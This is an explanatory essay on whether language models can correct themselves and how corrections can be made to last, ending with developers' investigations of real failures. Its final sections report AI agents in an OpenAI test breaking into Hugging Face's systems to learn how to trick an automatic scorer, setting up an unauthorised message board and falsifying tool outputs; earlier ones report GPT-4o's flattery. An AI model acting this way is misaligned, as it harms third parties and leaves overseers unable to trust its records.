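*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) compared different kinds of tasks. One was to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Finding them can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the clauses one by one. It also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The middle columns below convert the paper's counts into *f* and *b*.

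| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large, logical formulas | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard short answers | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than a third of its right answers to the multiple-choice questions into wrong ones, but none of its right answers about logical formulas. Across the 23 subtasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, accuracy tended to improve more where answers were easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The measure of ease is rough because it comes from ratings by two other language models. Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points on logic puzzles and fell by 4 on film recommendations.

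Some of the short-answer gains may have come from the prompts. The first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", while the next asked it to examine the reasoning for errors. DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 35.3% to 47.0% in this test, perhaps partly because it had more room to reason the second time. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts contained no new information about the task, but the extra room could have helped anyway.

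*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, October 2025), a benchmark study, also reported favourable results. It tested 11 methods on questions about everyday knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. With Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, average accuracy rose from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The starting score was below that, which suggests that something other than poor reasoning held it down.

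The benchmark also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. A method called CoVe, in which the model writes and answers questions to check its own response, fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. At those rates, revision raises the accuracy of any system that starts below about 84%.

### Why the results disagree

First responses can score low because the scoring program can't find a final answer in the model's text and marks the response wrong, even when the reasoning is sound. Suppose 40 of 1,000 first responses work out the right figure but reach their length limit before stating it. If the second responses state the figure, accuracy rises by four percentage points even though no reasoning was corrected. If the second responses are the ones that run out of space, revision appears to make the answers worse.

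Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these effects:

total change = change among answers readable both times + gain from right answers that became readable − loss of right answers that became unreadable

In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, they had a larger effect than changes in the readable answers. Changing the prompt could make the same model appear to improve or get worse on the same task. For models with 4 to 12 billion weights, changes between readable answers had almost no net effect on accuracy. The smallest models did change their answers, often for the worse. When the researchers made models restate their existing reasoning in a format the program could always read, most of the apparent effect of unreadable answers disappeared. They note that the change measured among readable answers isn't a pure measure of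 reasoning, since revision also affects which answers are readable.

Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K may be partly due to an artificially low initial score. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after revision, but in Tie and colleagues' tests the same model scored 81.6% on a sample of the same problems without any revision. The model's mathematical ability can't explain the gap, so Zhang's first prompt or scoring method probably lowered the initial score. Despite the overall gain, revision made 19% of the initially correct answers wrong.

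Across 29 models and three sets of questions, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 comparisons. Most of the losses came from yes-or-no questions about a passage of text, where changing a right answer always makes it wrong. Starting accuracy, the ease of checking and the quality of the first prompt therefore explain much of the disagreement between studies. The pharmacist's question is an unfavourable case for self-correction because the model can't check a remembered dose the way it can check a multiplication.

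### Detecting, locating and repairing

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, January 2026) tested the three steps separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, using models that were already old: GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat. Li kept only the wrong solutions, asked the models whether each was correct, and separately asked them to fix it.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with its own hint |
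|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed more errors than it detected, probably because it sometimes solved a problem correctly on the second try without recognising that its first solution was wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo detected most of its errors but fixed few of them. Its high detection rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. Li didn't test how often the models rejected correct solutions, so the study also can't show whether revision would raise overall accuracy.

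The hint was the model's own guess about which step had gone wrong. Li says such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed 8 errors with them and 5 without. A wrong guess could easily mislead a model. Earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, which Zhang cites, found that models had trouble finding an error themselves but could often fix it if someone showed them where it was.

Li also argues that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. The evidence is thin, because it rests on DeepSeek-Chat fixing 5 of 30 errors, and the models themselves classified the error types.

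In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026), Chen, Su and colleagues showed that whether a model detects an error can depend on who appears to have made it. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept 30 tasks in which the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some runs they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the system's memory.

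Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the false claims in its own mathematical reasoning, but it rejected 87% of them when they also appeared as memory entries. GPT-4o's rejection rate rose from 40% to 90% when the claims came from a user. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one new source label significantly increased rejections, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repetition alone didn't explain the increases. For Qwen2.5 72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised rejections by only about 7 points.

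However, the models' final answers were about as accurate as before. They had often worked out the right value without mentioning the false one. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that models often repaired errors planted in their reasoning, sometimes openly and sometimes implicitly. An implicit repair still gives the user the right answer, but someone reading the log later may not notice the error. In both studies the researchers had planted the errors, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to recognise because it was inclined to make them.

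### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can also train models to get better at finding and correcting their own errors. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Zhang cites 2025 work by Kumar and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues that used this method to train models to check and correct their own answers. If the score depends only on the final answer, a model can do well by getting its first answer right and never changing it. Rewarding improvement could let the model score higher by starting with a worse answer.

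Models trained to reason at length often catch errors before they finish their first response. In a small test of 57 trials by Chen, Su and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, which learnt to reason through reinforcement learning, rejected every planted error, even when the error appeared only in its own reasoning. But Qwen3-30B, another reasoning model, rejected only 53%, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will catch errors.

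An extra round of revision also helps less if the model has already checked its work. Gemini 3 Pro gained little on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and Tie and colleagues found only marginal gains for DeepSeek-V3. They also tested models fine-tuned for correction, with mixed results. The best, a mathematics model, scored 70% on difficult problems, compared with 42% for the baseline. But they compared several different models with the same baseline, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from learning to correct errors.

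### Feedback from tests and tools

If a model writes a program and a test fails, the system detects the error without relying on the model's judgement. The error message may also name the line where the program stopped, which helps to locate the error. The model then only has to repair it, and running the test again shows whether the repair worked.

Tie and colleagues tested a method called Reflexion with and without external tools. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 69.5% without tools and rose to 88.0% with them. On GSM8K, it fell from 86.5% to 67.6% without tools and rose to 89.9% with them. But another method, CRITIC, lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 77.5% even with tools.

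Feedback is only as reliable as its source. In a separate analysis of failed corrections, Tie and colleagues attributed 22% to outdated or incorrect evidence that the system had retrieved. If the pharmacist's assistant checks its answer by searching the hospital's document store again, it will find the same old leaflet and confirm 40 mg. A check against the regulator's current database would be much more useful. Similarly, if a programmer has written 40 as a test's expected value, a program that correctly returns 20 will fail the test.

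Models can also fail to make good use of correct feedback. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave small models their own wrong reasoning and the right answer. Each model had to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then retry the question with it. A model that understood its mistake should have been able to write a useful hint. Average accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points, and many hints were vague, illogical or empty. Longer hints tended to produce smaller gains.

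In this test, a model must write a useful hint about its mistake and then use it, so a model that understands its mistake might still do poorly. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and much larger ones might do better. The test is also harder than accepting a correction. If the pharmacist pastes in the current leaflet, the assistant only has to copy the 20.

### Giving way to a user who is wrong

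A system that accepts corrections too readily will also accept wrong ones. Suppose the assistant correctly gives the limit as 20 mg, and a pharmacist who remembers the old limit insists it is 40 mg. If the assistant changes its answer, it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

Even a request to check can make a model more likely to change its answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is partly why GPT-3.5 did so badly on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look plausible. Zhang compared five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider yes-or-no answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording did the least harm. Compared with it, more forceful requests to switch changed more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The pharmacist's "are you sure?" may therefore act as a hint that the answer is wrong.

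Models can resist a false claim when they can check it. Chen, Su and colleagues gave models false claims about problems the models had already solved correctly, and presented the claims as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models adopted the claims in at most one task in 30 (3.3%), though with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 17%. When the researchers put the false claims in Qwen2.5 72B's own reasoning, it adopted them in 83% of cases.

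The resistance also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told the model to treat a memory entry as true without verifying it, adoption rose from 3.3% to 70%. A hospital could cause the same problem by instructing its assistant to trust whatever is in the document store. The test also gave the models only a single claim about arithmetic or logic. A user who keeps insisting on a dose that the model can't recalculate might well persuade it more often.

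The hospital would have to test an assistant with both good and bad corrections to find out whether it responds to evidence or just to pressure. If it switches to 20 mg when a pharmacist says 20 and to 80 mg when she says 80, it is only following her.

### Does a correct revision show that the system knows why it erred?

An assistant can correct an answer without understanding what was wrong with it. It may have deferred to the user or solved the problem again from the beginning. It may also have been lucky. If it gives a wrong dose 95% of the time, asking again would still produce a right answer about once in 20 tries.

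The assistant's explanation that the old leaflet caused its error may not be faithful. A better test is whether the explanation predicts mistakes in other conversations. If the leaflet was the cause, other old leaflets should lead to similar mistakes. Lee notes that most studies of self-correction look at a single interaction and don't compare a model's explanation of its error with its performance in other sessions. An assistant that correctly predicted which of its other answers were wrong for the same reason would give much better evidence that it had found the cause than one that merely changed 40 to 20.

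## Can a correction be made to last?

Suppose the pharmacist pastes the current leaflet into the conversation and the assistant changes its answer to 20 mg. The next morning a colleague opens a new conversation, asks the same question and gets 40 mg. The correction was only text in the first conversation's context, so it affected every token the model produced after it but didn't change the model's weights. The colleague's context contained the old leaflet but not the correction. The first pharmacist could also lose the correction if her conversation became so long that the software dropped its oldest messages.

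The developer might later train a new model on the conversation, but the correction would then be one text against three thousand old web pages. A correction lasts only if it changes something later conversations also use: the text the software puts in the context, a program that checks the output, or the model's weights.

### Corrections outside the weights

The hospital's simplest repair is to replace the leaflet in its document store. In the earlier example, this prevented far more wrong doses than deleting the leaflet. The new leaflet helps everyone whose question triggers a search that finds it, but not when the assistant answers without searching or the search finds another copy of the old leaflet. Search software often keeps its own index of the text, so the old figure can remain there until the software rebuilds the index.

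Some assistants have a memory, which is a set of notes that the software saves from one conversation and adds to the context of later ones. A note with the new limit would help the pharmacist who made the correction, but her colleagues' assistants may have separate memories. Errors also last in a memory as easily as corrections do, so if the dosing agent has saved "limit 40 mg" in its notes, someone has to find and delete that note even after the leaflet is replaced.

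The hospital could instead add the new limit to its standing instructions, which apply to all its conversations. This works for a handful of facts, but thousands of corrections would fill much of the context. Somebody also has to keep the instructions up to date, because if the limit changes again, the outdated instruction will do the same damage as the old leaflet.

An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it. The hospital could use one to block any reply that contains both the name of the medicine and "40 mg". This would catch the usual wording of the error, but not "four 10 mg tablets a day". It would also block "the limit fell from 40 mg to 20 mg", which is true and useful.

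### Fine-tuning and earlier versions

None of these repairs helps another hospital that rents the same model. To correct the answer for other customers, the developer could fine-tune the model on many differently worded questions about the medicine, each with the right limit. The model might then give the 20 mg limit without being supplied a document. But fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change the model's behaviour on other subjects, as Kowal and colleagues' experiments with bad medical advice showed. The developer may also have to repeat the work for its next model.

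An operator can also return to an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. This undoes all of the update's changes, including its improvements. Returning to an earlier version wouldn't remove the old dose, because that version had learnt it too.

### Editing one fact in the weights

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced a more precise method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats part of a model's MLP as a look-up table, in which a list of numbers that represents a subject (the key) brings up a list that represents what the model has learnt about it (the value). An edit takes five steps:

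1. Find where the model recalls facts. The researchers scrambled the model's numbers for the subject's name, so that it got the answer wrong, and then restored the original numbers one place at a time. The places that brought the right answer back were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.
2. Choose one of these layers and take the table of weights *W* that turns a key *k* into a value *Wk*.
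3. Record the key *k*\* for the subject, averaged over several short texts that end with its name.
4. Search for a new value *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model treats the subject as being.
5. Change *W* so that *k*\* brings up *v*\*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

*W*new = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

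Here *C* records how keys vary in ordinary text, so that the edit can avoid disturbing the common ones. Suppose a tiny model has learnt two things about each of two medicines:

| | Medicine A, key (1, 0) | Medicine B, key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit in mg | 40 | 10 |
| Number of 10 mg tablets allowed per day | 4 | 1 |

These four numbers are *W*. To lower A's limit to 20 mg, we change its value from (40, 4) to (20, 4), a difference of (−20, 0). If *C* is the identity matrix, the formula adds this difference to A's column. The model now gives 20 mg for A, and its figures for B haven't changed. But it still allows four 10 mg tablets of A, which is 40 mg.

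The edit can also change something it shouldn't. A rare medicine with a similar name might have the key (0.6, 0.8). The edit would lower its limit from 0.6 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 32 mg to 0.6 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 mg. In a real model, keys and values have thousands of entries, and no single entry stands for a dose. The same researchers soon developed MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of edits at once by spreading the changes over several layers.

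### Ripple effects

The four tablets are an example of the ripple problem, in which an edit changes one fact but not its consequences. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, to measure this. It checks, for instance, whether the new fact also appears when a question uses another name for the subject or needs a further step of reasoning. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that edit weights scored below 50% on these ripple effects. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, which is a good reason for the hospital to start with the leaflet.

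A newer test found that edits also damage other facts about the same subject that should not have changed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 edits from RippleEdits on several models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. After successful edits, these two scored between 41% and 65% on those other facts. The scores aren't comparable across methods, because each covers only the edits that passed a check, and that number ranged from 18 to 99. Even so, a hospital that edited the dose would have to retest everything else the assistant says about the medicine.

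### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training data, in this case the old web pages. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never been trained on them. Retraining without the pages would achieve this exactly. SISA, another exact method, uses fewer resources. It splits the training data into parts and keeps intermediate copies of the model, so that the developer has to redo the training only for the parts that held the unwanted text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says even this takes too many resources for large language models. It would also save little in the pharmacist's case. If the developer had split the data at random into 100 parts, each would contain about 30 of the three thousand pages, and the training would have to be redone for all 100.

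Approximate unlearning accepts a small difference from the retrained model. A common guarantee is that, for every possible outcome *S*,

P(unlearned model gives *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model gives *S*) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. Suppose a retrained model would answer 40 mg 5% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the unlearned model could do so at most 1.105 × 5% + 1% = 6.5% of the time. The guarantee would also survive later training, since the two models would remain equally close if the developer fine-tuned both in the same way.

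The methods that are practical for large models usually come without such a proof. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that this often hides knowledge without erasing it. A specially constructed prompt or harmless fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back.

Fine-tuning can bring back removed facts even when the new training data doesn't contain them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of business questions, then undid this by fine-tuning it on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. The 2026 paper argues that a shared topic has only a limited effect and that similar sentence structure matters more. If so, a hospital might bring back the old 40 mg dose by fine-tuning an unlearned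 model on sentences like "The maximum daily dose of this medicine is 30 mg", even if the sentences were all about other medicines.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why unlearnt knowledge returns. A model's internal numbers vary a great deal in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Existing methods mostly change the main directions, where further training easily reverses the changes. Changes in the minor directions proved harder to undo, and a method that targets them greatly reduced how much knowledge returned in tests on hazardous biology, cyberattacks and years. An operator therefore can't conclude that knowledge is gone just because the model no longer gives it, and a test should include some fine-tuning before asking again. Even if a model has unlearnt the wrong figure of 40 mg, it still needs to learn the correct figure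 of 20 mg.

### Does finding the cause help with the repair?

Tracing clearly helps the hospital. If replacing the leaflet changes the answer on replay, the hospital has found both a cause and a repair. The connection between finding a cause and repairing it is weaker inside the model. Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that ROME's method of locating a fact didn't predict which layer was best to edit.

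The same question arises with training data. Once an influence function has ranked the training examples, an obvious repair is to delete the ones that did harm or give the helpful ones more weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared these repairs with keeping an example's question and replacing its answer. They wanted to train models to say when a question can't be answered. In one of the examples that supposedly did harm, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the answer confidently compared them.

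The researchers ranked the fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and chose 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, and each time fine-tuned again from the same starting model with the data in the same order. Throughout training, they measured how often the model declined to answer unanswerable questions.

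Deleting or upweighting examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers as admissions of ignorance made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to encourage answering had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting random examples. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples often caused a large early change that gradually faded. Rewriting the supposedly harmful ones could cause a change that built slowly and was still growing late in training, although Gemma3-4B didn't follow this pattern.

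They repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of dangerous requests. Higher scores are better, and a low XSTest score here means the model refuses harmless requests.

| Change to the examples | How they chose the examples | Harmful requests | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | supposedly harmful | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| Double weight | supposedly helpful | 0.779 | 0.536 |
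| Rewritten to refuse | supposedly helpful | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | at random | 0.795 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to comply | supposedly helpful | 0.334 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to comply | at random | 0.346 | 0.444 |

Influence scores were useful for finding examples to rewrite as refusals, since rewriting random ones barely changed the score on harmful requests. But the model also refused many more requests needlessly. For making the model comply, random examples worked almost as well as selected ones on this test. They worked less well on another test, HarmBench, where the score was 0.416 with selected examples and 0.631 with random ones (lower means more compliance).

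Kowal and colleagues did get a large effect from deletion, perhaps because half of their data was harmful and the behaviour came from those examples. Luo and colleagues used ordinary data, where the model could learn the same habit from many other examples. Deletion leaves those other examples in place, whereas a replacement gives the model something new to learn. Their curves cover a single fine-tuning run, so they can't show whether the change would last through another.

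### Correcting false statements about people

Unlike a hospital, which can choose whichever repair works, a person about whom a chatbot makes false statements depends on the developer for a correction. However, Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them, and Article 5 requires the data to be accurate.

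The Austrian privacy organisation noyb tested these rules in April 2024 with a complaint about ChatGPT, which had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, told Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date, arguing that it couldn't be corrected. OpenAI said it could block data on prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. The hospital's "40 mg" filter has the same weakness, though it affects one dose rather than all information about a person.

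The second complaint (noyb, 2025) concerns a more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It got his home town and number of sons right. Noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

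By then ChatGPT could search the web, and it no longer described Holmen as a murderer. According to Dawn (2025), Noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system. If the model's weights still make the story likely, web search corrects it only as the new leaflet corrects the dose. But nobody has shown where the story came from. The Decoder couldn't reproduce it, and noted that Holmen's earlier prompts might have influenced the reply. If the model invented the crime, there may be no false document to delete, and removing true facts about him might not stop it from inventing other false claims.

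The *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a separate complaint from someone who asked OpenAI for all the personal data used in training. OpenAI answered that the data has no index by person. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that this wouldn't find every mention of someone. It searched for the complainant's address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs. Such a filter can improve the next model, but it doesn't change the current model's weights.

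In May 2024, a taskforce of European regulators concluded that technical impossibility can't justify breaking the rules, according to The Decoder. It also found that OpenAI's measures weren't sufficient to meet the accuracy requirement, according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce's observation that OpenAI suggested erasure to people when rectification wasn't feasible. In its privacy policy for users outside Europe, as quoted by ConductAtlas, OpenAI now invites people to request "a correction or removal" of false statements about them.

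Neither noyb complaint has led to a decision. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it didn't have sole jurisdiction, and by January 2025 the first complaint was with the Irish regulator, as noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records. It was still pending two years and five months after it was filed, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The Irish regulator also took over Holmen's case, which noyb lists as pending too.

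Italy's regulator fined OpenAI in November 2024, but on other grounds, including failure to report a data breach and to show a legal basis for training. The Court of Rome annulled that order on 18 March 2026 on jurisdiction alone, without examining the alleged violations, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains.

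## How far have investigations of real failures traced the cause?

The hospital and the people who complained to noyb could see little more than what an assistant wrote. The model's developer also has the training records, the weights and a history of changes to its servers. After four incidents in 2025 and 2026, developers used these to look for the cause and published what they found. They traced the cause furthest when the fault was in ordinary software.

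### Three bugs in the software around Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic began investigating late that month. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the software that runs the model.

A routing bug introduced on 5 August sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. A separate configuration error on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the reply.

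The remaining bug was in the step that finds the most probable tokens before the software draws one. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the list when the temperature was zero, and its engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the cause, a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, in which the fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

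Suppose a model gives "20" a probability of 0.90, "40" a probability of 0.07, and everything else 0.03. If "20" drops off the list of candidate tokens, the software shares out the probability among the rest, and the chance of "40" rises to 0.07 / 0.10 = 70%. If the software then picked "40", an investigator who examined the model's scores would still find that it strongly favoured the right dose. The error would not have come from an old leaflet, and an attribution graph would explain why the model preferred 20, not why the software picked 40.

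Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the fault, which is about as strong as evidence of a cause gets, and they switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens. The company confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, but it could never reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. Whether the fault appeared depended on the batch size, the operations that ran before or after it, and even whether debugging tools were on. A Sonnet 4 user who got one strange answer that month therefore can't find out whether this bug produced it.

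The search took weeks partly because the bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

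### Where the goblins came from

In 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5 models kept using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes the habit to the training for "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose.

The first clue was that responses with the Nerdy setting made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026). A Nerdy response therefore had, on average, almost 80 times as many mentions as any other. That difference alone doesn't show that the setting caused the mentions, since people who choose it might like to talk about fantasy games.

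A comparison of training scores gave better evidence. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained words such as "goblin" with outputs that didn't. One reward signal gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned creatures than to otherwise similar ones. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, which explains how the habit could grow without anyone asking for it. Later training could spread it to other settings.

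OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often, so removing the setting had a clear effect. But GPT-5.5, which never had the setting, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the habit was probably already in its weights.

For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Making both changes was a sensible way to fix the problem, but if later models stop mentioning goblins, nobody will know how much each change contributed. It is also harder to explain why a signal meant to reward a playful style favoured goblins in particular.

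### Why GPT-4o became too flattering

OpenAI was less successful in tracing why its April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had combined a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to memory, fresher data and other adjustments. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

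The scores below are invented, but they illustrate how this can happen:

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reward from users' ratings | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Total if ratings count for 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With these scores, training favours flattery over honesty once the ratings count for more than 37.5% of the total. Several small changes could each look harmless but together push the ratings' share past that point.

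To find out how much each of the three changes contributed, OpenAI would have had to train models with all eight combinations of them, from none to all three. OpenAI usually tests adjustments separately and then combines them, so it may already have had five of the eight models: the old model, one for each change, and the full update. Measuring flattery in those five would have been a good start. In its account, OpenAI reports no such comparison and calls its explanation an "early assessment".

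The account is much more specific about the decisions people made. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

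OpenAI was able to repair the damage without knowing the full cause. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. If the new tests work, they should catch a similar update whichever change is responsible, but engineers would still not know which changes to leave out.

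### What the Hugging Face records could show

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events, and its own AI agents had reconstructed the sequence in hours, but it still didn't know which model had driven the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day. The attacking agents had been taking one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests.

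Hugging Face's later reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions span roughly four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half of those days. Some news reports gave the shorter period for all 17,600 actions, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face had to correct its own wording. An investigator who relied on the shorter period would have missed about two days of logs.

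Records of what the agents did weren't enough to establish why they did it. Hugging Face used its own logs and records it had retrieved from an outside server the agents had used. It concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), whose investigators had access to the agents' written reasoning, found instead that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had less reason to look for a solution. A chain of thought can leave out a real cause, but these investigators could also compare it with the messages the agents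 sent one another.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The researchers also had about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

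To check the transcripts for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 gives this estimate a standard error of about three percentage points. Most transcripts were missing a little, and none had times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

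At least 96 transcripts (over 7%) contained tool outputs that the agents had falsified. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones, since a good forgery would be hard to notice. A tamper-evident log wouldn't have helped, because it protects false records too. In an October 2026 post, METR argued that companies should treat the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

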